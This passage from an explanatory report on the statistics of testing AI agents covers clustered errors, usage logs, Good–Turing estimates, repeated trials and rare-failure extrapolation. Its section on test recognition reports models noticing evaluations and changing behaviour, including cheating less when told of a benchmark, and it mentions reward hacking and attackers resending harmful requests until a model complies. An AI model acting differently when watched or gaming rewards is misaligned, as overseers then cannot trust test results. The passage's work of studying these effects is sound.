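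In the running example, 1% of tasks are fragile and fail half the time. Suppose these are all requests to clean up a test environment. If 5% of templates are of this kind, and one in five of their tasks is fragile, each clean-up template has an average failure rate of 10%. All other templates have a rate of zero, so μ is still 0.5%. The variance between families is

σ_f² = 0.05 × 0.1² − 0.005² = 0.000475.

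This leaves 0.002 of the between-task variance for σ_t², and σ_w² is 0.0025 as before. For 50 templates with 200 prompts each and one run per prompt, the variance is

0.000475/50 + 0.002/10,000 + 0.0025/10,000 = 0.00000995.

The variance of a single run is 0.004975, which is 500 times as large. The 10,000 prompts are therefore worth 500 independent tasks, and this number is their *effective sample size*. Other ways of spending 10,000 runs give these results:

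| Templates | Prompts from each | Trials of each | Standard error (percentage points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 0.34 | 423 |
| 50 | 200 | 1 | 0.32 | 500 |
| 500 | 20 | 1 | 0.12 | 3,554 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 10,000 |

With 50 templates, the effective sample size can't exceed about 524, however many prompts the program generates.

Clustering also makes a clean record more likely. There is an 8% chance that none of the 50 templates involves a clean-up, in which case the agent passes all 10,000 prompts. If the fragile tasks instead made up every prompt in 1% of templates, the chance of a clean record would be 61% and the effective sample size would be only 100. An evaluator who knows nothing about how failures cluster therefore has to use the number of templates as n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8% after 50 clean templates, compared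 with 0.03% after 10,000 clean independent tasks.

### Clustered standard errors

When a test has produced enough failures, the evaluator can estimate the effect of families from the results. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, a method from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ).

SE is the ordinary standard error for n tasks, s_ic is the score of task i in family c, and s̄ is the average score. For every pair of tasks in the same family, the formula multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average. The product is positive if both tasks fail or both succeed, and negative if only one fails. If tasks in a family tend to fail or succeed together, the products add up to a positive number and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

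Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Families | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
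| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less independent information. RACE-H loses little information because it has only three or four questions per passage and the answers about one passage are only weakly related. Calculated from the design effect, the correlation within a family is about 0.09 for RACE-H and 0.28 for MGSM. Miller concludes that the published confidence intervals for the Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow.

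The evaluator has to decide what counts as a family. If all 50 templates use the same three sets of files, and failures depend on the files, there are only three families. Grouping by the widest unit the evaluator sampled also accounts for repeated trials, since all trials of a task belong to the same family. But the formula for the clustered standard error works only if many families have failures. In the running example, only 2.5 of the 50 templates involve clean-ups on average, so the standard error would depend on two or three templates.

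### Prompts written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to write test prompts, which can produce near-duplicates even without a visible template. *STELLAR-E* (2026), a system for generating tests, uses small batches because larger ones often contain repeated items. Each run produces about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs from 20 topics, with a filter that removes similar items. If failures depend mainly on the topic, the filtered pairs still form only 20 families.

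Repetition can be hard to notice. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) found that nearly 80% of a large collection of machine-written medical text was redundant, although a reader looking at sample records would not have seen this. Most of the redundancy was word-for-word repetition. In a sample of 76,400 passages, searching for near-duplicates instead of only exact copies lowered the share of unique passages by just 1.5 percentage points. Model-written test prompts may instead repeat one idea in many different wordings, particularly when the developer has asked for variety.

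Comparing the wording catches such copies only if the words are similar. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) therefore measures redundancy in two ways, by the similarity of the prompts' text and by the correlation between different models' results on them. It found high overlap of both kinds in many benchmarks. The correlation between results is more relevant to the variance because it shows which tasks tend to fail together. But when failures are rare, there are too few to calculate this correlation.

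Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, compare test cases by the fixes they require. For each unsafe case in an existing benchmark for tool-using agents, a language model writes a rule that would prevent it, such as an instruction to confirm the recipient before a transfer. The researchers add these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. They count a newly generated case as not covered by the benchmark if it still leads to unsafe behaviour with all the rules in place. More than 20% of their generated cases met this standard. This figure doesn't estimate how often the agent would be unsafe in use, because the cases were generated and many were designed to cause trouble.

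Their generator also shows how to get more variety. Asking a model directly for test cases tends to produce obvious failures, so they first have it list sequences of tool calls that could go wrong. For example, an agent might silently choose between two search results, act on an out-of-date detail or fail to check that an action worked. The model then writes scenarios for each sequence, varying the user and how much they delegate. One experiment used 25 such categories with 20 cases each. These 500 cases are more varied than 500 versions of one idea, but a cautious analyst would still treat them as 25 families of related cases.

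But removing every near-duplicate can make a test worse. If 3% of customers send almost the same request, a random sample of 10,000 requests will contain about 300 versions of it. Each version is an independent draw, and together they give the request its proper weight. Deleting all but one would reduce that weight from 3% to about 0.01%. Near-duplicates make a test less informative when they come from how the evaluator generated the tasks, but they belong in a random sample of real use.

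### Bounds hold only for the distribution sampled

Tasks can be independent and still come from the wrong distribution. Suppose the evaluator draws 10,000 independent requests from customers who rarely use linked folders, so that only 0.1% of the tasks are fragile, compared with 1% in deployment. The test will produce about five failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.11%, but the true rate in deployment is 0.5%. Adding tasks from the same customers would only narrow the margin of error around 0.05%, the failure rate for those customers.

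*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes how this can happen with conventional software. Some critical programs have a maintenance mode that gives engineers access to internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches it on, and the program then routinely fails at its normal job. The developer's records of past use leave this mode out because it seems irrelevant to ordinary operation. A new customer may not know the mode exists, and their equipment may occasionally send the combination that activates it. By the rule of three, 30,000 uses without a failure support a bound of one failure in 10,000. If the new equipment sends the combination once every 1,000 uses, the program will fail at least ten times as often as that bound.

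If a share δ of deployment falls outside what the test distribution covers, and the rest matches, the failure rate in deployment can exceed the rate in the test by at most δ. Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter, concluding that past and future inputs must have identical distributions because even one difference can invalidate the result. If Design B records no failures and 1% of deployment is outside the test's coverage, the bound rises from 0.03% to 1.03%. A claim of fewer than one failure per 1,000 uses would require the uncovered share to be below 0.1%, unless the evaluator has other evidence about that share.

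A program's inputs also include its surroundings. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working. Testers could not have found this dependence from a list of user requests, because GPS reception was not part of any request. For the support agent, the surroundings include the file system, network delays and other programs that change files while it works.

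### Operational profiles and usage logs

An *operational profile* describes the deployment distribution as a weighted list of task types. Software engineers use such profiles for *operational testing*. Littlewood and Wright define this as testing with cases that have the same statistical properties as real use (*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*).

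A profile lets the evaluator test risky tasks more often than they occur and then correct for this. Suppose clean-ups are 5% of the support agent's requests, and the evaluator uses half of the 10,000 runs on them. With one run per task, about 500 of the 5,000 clean-up tasks will fail. The estimate of μ is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for Design B. An upper bound on μ would have to include about another 0.06 points, because seeing no failures in the other 5,000 tasks doesn't rule out a low failure rate. But if clean-ups are actually 10% of requests, μ is 1%, and more test runs would not reveal that the 5% figure was wrong.

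Usage logs can supply both the tasks and their weights. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to forecast bad replies. For privacy and technical reasons, they used only conversations from people who allowed their data to improve models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. They also removed identifying information. They say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. For an agent that works on files, excluding attachments would remove many of the requests that matter most.

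Logs also go out of date. Logs from a long period cover seasonal changes, but those from recent weeks may be more like what the system will see after release. Williams and colleagues used long periods and later suspected that recent data would have been better. For many kinds of bad reply, they found that the rate varied more during one model's use than it changed when the next model replaced it, though changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this. A new system can also attract new requests. If the support agent becomes good at clean-ups, customers may ask for more of them.

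Across 60 comparisons, their predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores it. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Using old requests therefore caused less error than the unrealistic simulation, and a larger sample would not have fixed either problem.

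### Kinds of failure the test has not shown

Even a random sample of real use will miss some kinds of failure. *Good–Turing estimation* gives the approximate chance that the next task will show a kind that has not appeared so far:

chance of an unseen kind ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of tasks. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts.

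The formula works because a kind seen only once was nearly missed. If kind k occurs in a share q_k of tasks, the chance that it is absent from n tasks and appears in the next is q_k(1 − q_k)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n tasks is nq_k(1 − q_k)^(n−1). Dividing this by n gives q_k(1 − q_k)^(n−1), which is almost the same as the first chance. Summing over all kinds gives the formula.

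Suppose Design B has produced 50 failures. In 31 of them the agent followed linked folders, in 12 it confused projects with similar names, and in four it used an out-of-date path. The other three each had a cause seen only once. Then f₁ is 3, and the chance that the next task produces a new kind of failure is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At a failure rate of 0.5%, roughly one failure in 17 after release would be of a kind not seen in the test.

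The estimate is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, for any distribution, the estimate is within 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ. For 10,000 tasks and 95% confidence, this margin is 5.1 percentage points, about 170 times the estimate. The actual error is probably far smaller when failures are rare, but proving a margin of 0.03 percentage points with this formula would take about 285 million tasks.

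The result also depends on how the evaluator groups failures into kinds. If all 50 failures count as "deleted the wrong file", f₁ is zero and so is the estimate. If each failure counts as its own kind, the estimate is 0.5%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats its estimates as upper bounds because its grouping method leaves paraphrases separate, which inflates the number of items seen once. An evaluator should fix the grouping rule before looking at the results.

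Good–Turing estimation also needs independent tasks. In Design A, a single fragile task fails about 250 times, and 200 prompts from one template can produce 20 copies of the same failure. Both patterns leave few kinds of failure with a count of one, so the estimate is too low. When tasks come from templates, it is better to divide the number of kinds of failure that appeared in only one template by the number of templates. If no failures are observed, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, so the evaluator has to use the rule of three instead.

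Some recent work adapts the method to deployment decisions. The original formula assumes that the evaluator fixed n in advance, but *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound that remains valid if the evaluator checks results during testing and stops when they look good enough. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to operating conditions that appear in the data but too rarely to support a claim about reliability.

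### When the system recognizes the test

A language model may detect that a task is a test and act differently. Its p_i during the test then differs from its p_i in use, even if the request came straight from a customer. Suppose the support agent treats 90% of the tasks as tests, checks every folder carefully in those tasks, and never fails on them. The measured failure rate would be 0.05%, a tenth of the true rate. Running a million tasks would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

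Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), which draws on its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. This figure doesn't directly measure bias, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it, but an evaluator can't assume the model took the tasks for real use.

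Evidence on how behaviour changes is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests in an environment that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. If wrong deletions fell by the same factor as Fable 5.2's cheating, about five, a bound of 0.03% in the test would correspond to about 0.15% in use. The difference between two closely related models suggests that evaluators would have to measure this correction again for each new model.

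Testing can also make a system look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models on safety decisions during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, and the direction depended on whether the stated objective was correct. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will always show fewer failures when it recognizes a test.

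Developers' reports don't always provide enough information to correct for the effect of evaluation awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, where internal signals in 43% of the transcripts linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

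More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) built simulated coding work that four models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment. Williams and colleagues found that prompts from real conversations aroused suspicion about as often as live traffic, and far less often than traditional tests. An evaluator can also run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the failure rates. A difference would show that the signs matter, but finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized both versions as tests.

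## What repeating the same task can reveal

Design B runs 10,000 tasks once each and produces about 50 failures. That is enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but because each failed task ran only once, it might fail every time or once in 200 runs. The evaluator can find out only by repeating the task, and the answer affects how the developer should repair the agent and which customers will lose files.

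### Tasks that always fail and tasks that sometimes do

Suppose each customer of the support agent has one routine request and sends it 100 times. The table compares four patterns of failure, each with an overall failure rate of 0.5%.

| Pattern of failure | Chance that a failed task fails again on one rerun | Customers with at least one failure in 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Every task fails 0.5% of the time | 0.5% | 39% |
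| 10% of tasks fail 5% of the time | 5% | 9.9% |
| 1% of tasks fail half the time | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% of tasks always fail | 100% | 0.5% |

In every row, customers average 0.5 failures each. In the first row, many customers lose a file once or twice, while in the last, one customer in 200 loses a file every time and the others never do. Design B gives the same result for all four patterns, but rerunning its 50 failed tasks once would usually distinguish the first two rows from the last two.

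Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that a single accuracy score doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. The researchers, who ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, point out that a developer can make targeted repairs only in the first case. If the support agent repeatedly fails the same tasks, its developer can look for what those tasks have in common, such as linked folders.

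Random failures call for a general safeguard instead. If every task fails 0.5% of the time, the developer could require two independent runs to choose the same file before deleting anything. Both runs would fail in only 0.0025% of cases. This safeguard would not help with a task that always fails in the same way.

### Success on every trial

If a task fails with probability p and its trials are independent, then

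pass^k = (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one failure in k trials = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced *pass^k* as the chance that all k trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a single task with p = 1%, the two formulas give:

| Trials (k) | All succeed (pass^k) | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% |
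| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 95.1% |

The failure rate per trial is 1% in every row. Only the number of chances to fail has changed.

An older measure with a similar name, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. It is useful when someone can check the answers and keep a good one, but it is nearly useless for an agent that deletes files, because a later success does not restore a lost file. If the failure rate p is 1%, pass@2 is already 99.99%.

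To estimate pass^k from n trials with c successes, *τ-bench* divides the number of ways to choose k of the successes by the number of ways to choose k of all the trials. With nine successes in ten trials, pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 59%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because chance variation in the observed rate raises its powers more than it lowers them.

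Raising the overall success rate to the tenth power also gives the wrong average pass^10 when success rates differ across tasks, because of Jensen's inequality. In the running example, this calculation gives 0.995^10, or 95.1%, but the average pass^10 across tasks is 99.0%.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. They used three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved 88% at least once and 0.5% on all five. Most of its results therefore came from tasks that it usually solved or usually failed, though about 37%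 of tasks would have had mixed results over five attempts.

Repeated trials can also show how a change to a system affected it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduced a test of business agents with 507 tasks and 20 trials of each. Milletarì and Kundu used it to compare a model before and after further training. The success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of the five business areas, but the share of tasks the model solved at least once in 20 trials hardly changed. The training had mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, which a single trial per task could not have shown.

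### Repeated prompts in safety tests

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests from the public test sets AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A language model then labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

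Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 on 92.5% of requests. Three responses matched it on 95.1%, and ten on 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed, a single response matched the majority label of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one.

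Larsen concludes that one response per prompt is unreliable and recommends at least three. That is sound advice for classifying individual prompts, but the majority label is the wrong standard for estimating a failure rate. Suppose every prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time. The majority of 20 responses would almost never be harmful, so scoring prompts by majority would give a failure rate of about zero. One response per prompt would give the correct rate of 5% on average.

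The repeats are more useful for finding which requests the models answer inconsistently. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this definition, 89% of 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. A developer could respond by making the rules on copyright clearer.

The results also matter for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can send the same request until it works. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one compliant response, with a median of two attempts to get the first. That median excludes prompts that never produced compliance in 20 attempts but might in 1,000. For this kind of attacker, the right measure is the chance of at least one failure in k trials, not the average failure rate.

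Some of the instability came from the grader. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same text all five times for 154 prompts, yet the grader labelled those identical responses inconsistently for nine of the prompts. Two graders agreed on 89.1% of labels, and counting only the responses on which they agreed lowered the share of prompts with mixed labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns that this reduction doesn't measure grading noise, because the disputed responses may include real changes in behaviour. An evaluator who repeats trials should therefore also grade some identical outputs more than once.

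### The claim that shallow tests understate risk

Two papers by Broadwater (2026) make a stronger case for repetition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety test based on regulations and company policies. Four models answered each prompt three times at temperature zero in a "shallow" test. In a deeper test, they answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. The companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, concludes that shallow evaluation "systematically underestimates operational risk".

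Repeating a prompt does not change its expected failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, the expected share of failures is p whether the prompt is run three times or 100. More runs make the estimate for that prompt more precise and raise the chance of seeing at least one failure. A prompt with p = 1% has a 97% chance of producing no failures in three runs, but only a 37% chance in 100. The share of prompts with no observed failures must therefore fall as runs are added, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

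In Broadwater and Broadwater's data, going from 5 to 150 runs per prompt exposed many more failing prompts but barely changed the overall failure rate, which fits this account.

The problem was largely visible in the companion paper's shallow test too. The average failure rate was 14.4%, although 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures. The other 18.3% must have failed in nearly 80% of their runs, so most of the failures came from prompts that failed nearly every time. Both papers also describe a calibration test with the same failure rates at each temperature. The companion paper says the estimated rate rose from near zero as runs accumulated, while the other says the average was already above zero after one run, as it should have been.

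A comparison of two models seems at first to support the claim. In the shallow test, Gemma 3n E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.989, where 1 is perfectly safe. In 100 runs per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. But the scales differ. A response that avoids an explicit refusal scores 0.5 on the first scale and counts as a complete failure on the second. Such responses made up 14.1% of Gemma's total, and 80.5% were safe. On the first scale, Gemma's 100-run results therefore come to

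0.805 + 0.5 × 0.141 = 0.876.

The same calculation gives 0.924 for GPT-OSS. Both results are still well below the shallow scores. Chance does not plausibly explain the gaps, because the standard error of a score from 270 responses to these prompts would be at most 0.017. Since the expected score doesn't depend on the number of runs, something other than depth must have differed between the tests, perhaps the grading or the method of combining scores. Broadwater acknowledges that the two measures are not directly equivalent.

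The definition of failure also had a large effect. Counting only harmful responses gave failure rates of 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS. Adding responses without an explicit refusal raised these to 19.5% and 1.7%, and adding incoherent text raised GPT-OSS's rate to 7.8%. Repeating the task more times would not show which definition is right for a given use.

### From a fixed prompt set to deployment

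Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries to forecast incidents. For Gemma, this gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries. The forecast is right if the 100,000 queries are the 90 test prompts in equal numbers. But the test prompts all come from risk categories, and most users ask for other things. If one query in 1,000 resembled the test prompts and the rest never led to a failure, Gemma would produce about 20 failures per 100,000 queries. Broadwater says that the estimates depend on the conditions tested, which here include the choice of prompts.

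Even for estimating the failure rate on new prompts of the same kind, 9,000 responses provide less information than 9,000 independent responses would. If ρ were 0.6, close to the 0.63 implied by the earlier data for Qwen, they would provide about as much information as 150 independent responses. The standard error of Gemma's failure rate would then be about 3.2 percentage points, rather than the 0.4 an evaluator would calculate by treating all the responses as independent.

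Without a random sample of real traffic or an operational profile, repeating a task gives direct evidence about deployment only when the same input recurs in use, as with a fixed instruction that a company runs every night.

### Comparing two systems

Repeats are often more valuable for comparing two systems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much of the uncertainty in such comparisons comes from the choice of questions and how much from chance in the answers. Wang used *paired* comparisons, which average the differences between two models' scores on each question. If a question is hard for both models, its difficulty largely cancels out.

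Across many pairs of models and several tests, variation among a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers to each, it typically added more than twice as much. Averaging over repeated answers therefore made small differences between models much easier to detect. On the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 12 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable in an unpaired comparison. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

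This doesn't conflict with the case for distinct tasks, because the variance of a difference is not the variance of a rate. Suppose a new version of the support agent has the same fragile tasks as the old one but fails on them 40% of the time instead of 50%. The overall failure rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. The difference in failure probability is 0.1 on fragile tasks and zero on the others, so its variance across tasks is

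0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001² = 0.000099.

The within-task variances of the two versions add up to 0.01 × (0.25 + 0.24) = 0.0049, which is 98% of the total. ρ is therefore 0.02 for the difference, compared with 0.50 for the old version's own failure rate. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points when both versions attempt the same tasks.

| Tasks × trials for each version | Old version's failure rate | Difference between versions |
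|---|---|---|
| 20 × 500 | 1.11 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 × 10 | 0.052 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 × 1 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

With 10,000 tasks run once, the true difference of 0.1 points between the two versions is only 1.4 standard errors, too few to detect reliably. Running each task nine more times shrinks the standard error, so the same difference becomes about four standard errors. For comparing the versions, these repeats are almost as good as 90,000 new tasks and probably much cheaper. They are much less effective for measuring either version's own failure rate. Twenty tasks are too few for either purpose, even with repeats, because there is an 82% chance that none of them is fragile.

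The cancellation depends on the same tasks being difficult for both systems. If the new version fixed the old fragile tasks but failed half the time on a different 1% of tasks, ρ for the difference would be about 0.5 again. Wang's data only measure whether answers are correct, so safety failures may behave differently. Temperature also matters. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the answers contributed more noise than the questions at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2.

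Wang also gives an example in which repeating a test is misleading. Two models each see a random half of the test's answers during training, and one happens to see 5% more than the other. That model will score higher each time someone repeats the test, but it is no better at answering new questions.

Bjarnason and colleagues show how much an agent's score can vary between rounds of testing. When the same agent attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times, the gap between its best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs produced identical text for 93 tokens before their wording differed slightly. They then searched different places, and one run fixed the problem while the other broke the program.

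They calculate that, given typical variation between rounds, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes about 9 rounds per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These round counts apply to improvements on these 500 tasks. For the agent that solved 34.4%, scores varied between rounds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies a ρ of about 0.5. Even with unlimited repeats, the estimate of its success rate on new tasks would still have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

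### A two-stage test

An evaluator can combine the advantages of both designs by running many tasks once and then repeating a small number of them. With 10,000 runs for the support agent, the plan might be:

- **Stage one:** run 8,000 randomly drawn tasks once each.
- **Stage two, failed tasks:** run every task that failed another 25 times.
- **Stage two, passed tasks:** pick 100 of the tasks that passed at random and run each another 10 times.

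Stage one should produce about 40 failures. Its standard error is 0.079 percentage points, slightly more than Design B's 0.071. Rerunning the 40 failed tasks then takes 1,000 runs, and rerunning the 100 passed tasks takes another 1,000. If failures are more or less common than expected, the evaluator can adjust the number of repeats. The best split also depends on how much tasks and runs cost.

Rerunning failed tasks shows whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks or equally likely on every task. In the running example, about 500 of the 1,000 reruns will fail, and most of the rerun tasks will fail between 7 and 18 times out of 25. If every task failed 0.5% of the time, only about five reruns would fail. The share of reruns that fail also gives a direct estimate of ρ, which an ordinary pilot study can't provide for rare failures.

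Repeating passed tasks can reveal failures that the first run missed. For example, if 10% of tasks fail 5% of the time, the 100 tasks will include about ten of these, and the extra runs will probably expose several of them. Near misses in these runs can also help forecast failures too rare to appear.

The headline failure rate should come from stage one alone, which had 40 failures in 8,000 runs, or 0.5%. Adding all the later runs would give about 543 failures in 10,000 runs, or 5.4%, because the evaluator selected most of the failure-prone tasks in those runs for having already failed.

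A less obvious mistake makes the estimate too low. The evaluator might replace each failed task's score of 1 with its failure rate in the reruns, about 0.5, and leave every passed task at zero, which would give 20/8,000, or 0.25%. This lowers the scores of the fragile tasks that failed their first run without raising the scores of the roughly 40 fragile tasks that passed by luck.

Weights can remove this bias. About 7,960 tasks passed and the evaluator repeated 100 of them, so each of those 100 represents about 80 tasks. Each failed task represents only itself. Adding up the rerun failure rates with these weights and dividing by 8,000 gives the right answer on average. In the running example, however, this estimate is noisy and less reliable than the simple rate from stage one. There is about a 60% chance that none of the 100 passed tasks is fragile, which would give a result of about 0.25%,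 but a single fragile task would raise it to about 0.75%.

The evaluator also needs to weight the failed tasks to estimate how common each kind of task is. A task that fails half the time has a 50% chance of being among the failed tasks, so each one found represents about two in the full sample. The 40 failed tasks therefore suggest about 80 fragile tasks, or 1% of the 8,000. Tasks that fail 1% of the time would each represent about 100, but 25 reruns are too few to measure such a low probability.

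After repairing the agent, the developer can rerun the failed tasks to check the repair. If a task used to fail half the time, five runs without a failure are good evidence that the repair helped with that task. They do not show that the agent can now handle linked folders in general, because the developer may have fitted the repair to the known examples. Testing that requires new tasks with linked folders, and a new estimate of the overall failure rate requires a new random sample.

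## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

Suppose the support agent also has a worse fault that makes it delete a whole shared folder in one request in a million. A service that handles a million requests a day would lose about one folder daily. Design B, with 10,000 tasks run once each, has a 99% chance of never showing this fault. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 3 million tasks without a lost folder to show that the rate is below one in a million.

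When failures are too rare to count directly, evaluators can estimate their rate in two ways. They can measure how close each tested task comes to failing and extrapolate to untested tasks, which assumes that the untested tasks continue the pattern of the tested ones. They can also test failure-prone tasks more often than those tasks occur in use and then reweight the results to correct for this, which requires the test to include every kind of task that fails.

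### Extrapolating from near misses

A single run would probably not distinguish a task that fails once in 500 runs from one that fails once in a million. Jones and colleagues use each task's failure probability, p_i, to forecast the highest p_i among n deployment tasks from a test with far fewer tasks.

They measured p_i in several ways. The most direct was to sample many replies to a query and count the harmful ones. Another was to choose one harmful sentence in advance, such as a recipe for chlorine gas, and use the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability that it would write exactly that sentence. This takes less computation, since it needs only a single pass through the model, and it works for probabilities far too small to measure by sampling, but it misses every other wording of the same recipe.

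The forecast has four steps:

1. Convert each p_i to a score, ψ_i = −ln(−ln p_i). The score rises with p_i: it is −1.67 for a probability of 0.5%, −1.36 for 2% and 0.37 for 50%.
2. Take the ten highest scores. If the test had M tasks, treat the i-th highest score as the one that a share i/(M + 1) of all tasks exceed.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points, where S is the share of tasks that score above ψ.
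4. Set S to 1/n, solve for ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record-breaking values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel shape here, for which ln S falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises.

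### An extrapolation with numbers

Suppose an evaluator tests a version of the support agent on 1,000 tasks, many times each. The line through the ten highest scores passes through a failure probability of 0.5% at one task in 100 and 2% at one task in 1,000. Its slope is

a = (ln 0.001 − ln 0.01)/(−1.364 + 1.667) = −7.59,

and b is −17.26. For a million deployment tasks, ln n is 13.82, so the forecast score is −(13.82 − 17.26)/(−7.59) = −0.454, which corresponds to a probability of 21%.

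| One task in | Failure probability at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | Fitted to the test |
| 1,000 | 2% | Fitted to the test |
| 10,000 | 5.6% | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | 12% | Extrapolated |
| 1,000,000 | 21% | Extrapolated |

No tested task failed much more than 2% of the time, yet the evaluator would expect a million tasks to include one that fails about 20% of the time. This forecast is sensitive to the fitted points. If the line had passed through 1.5% instead of 2% at one task in 1,000, the forecast would be 12%, and if it had passed through 3%, the forecast would be 36%.

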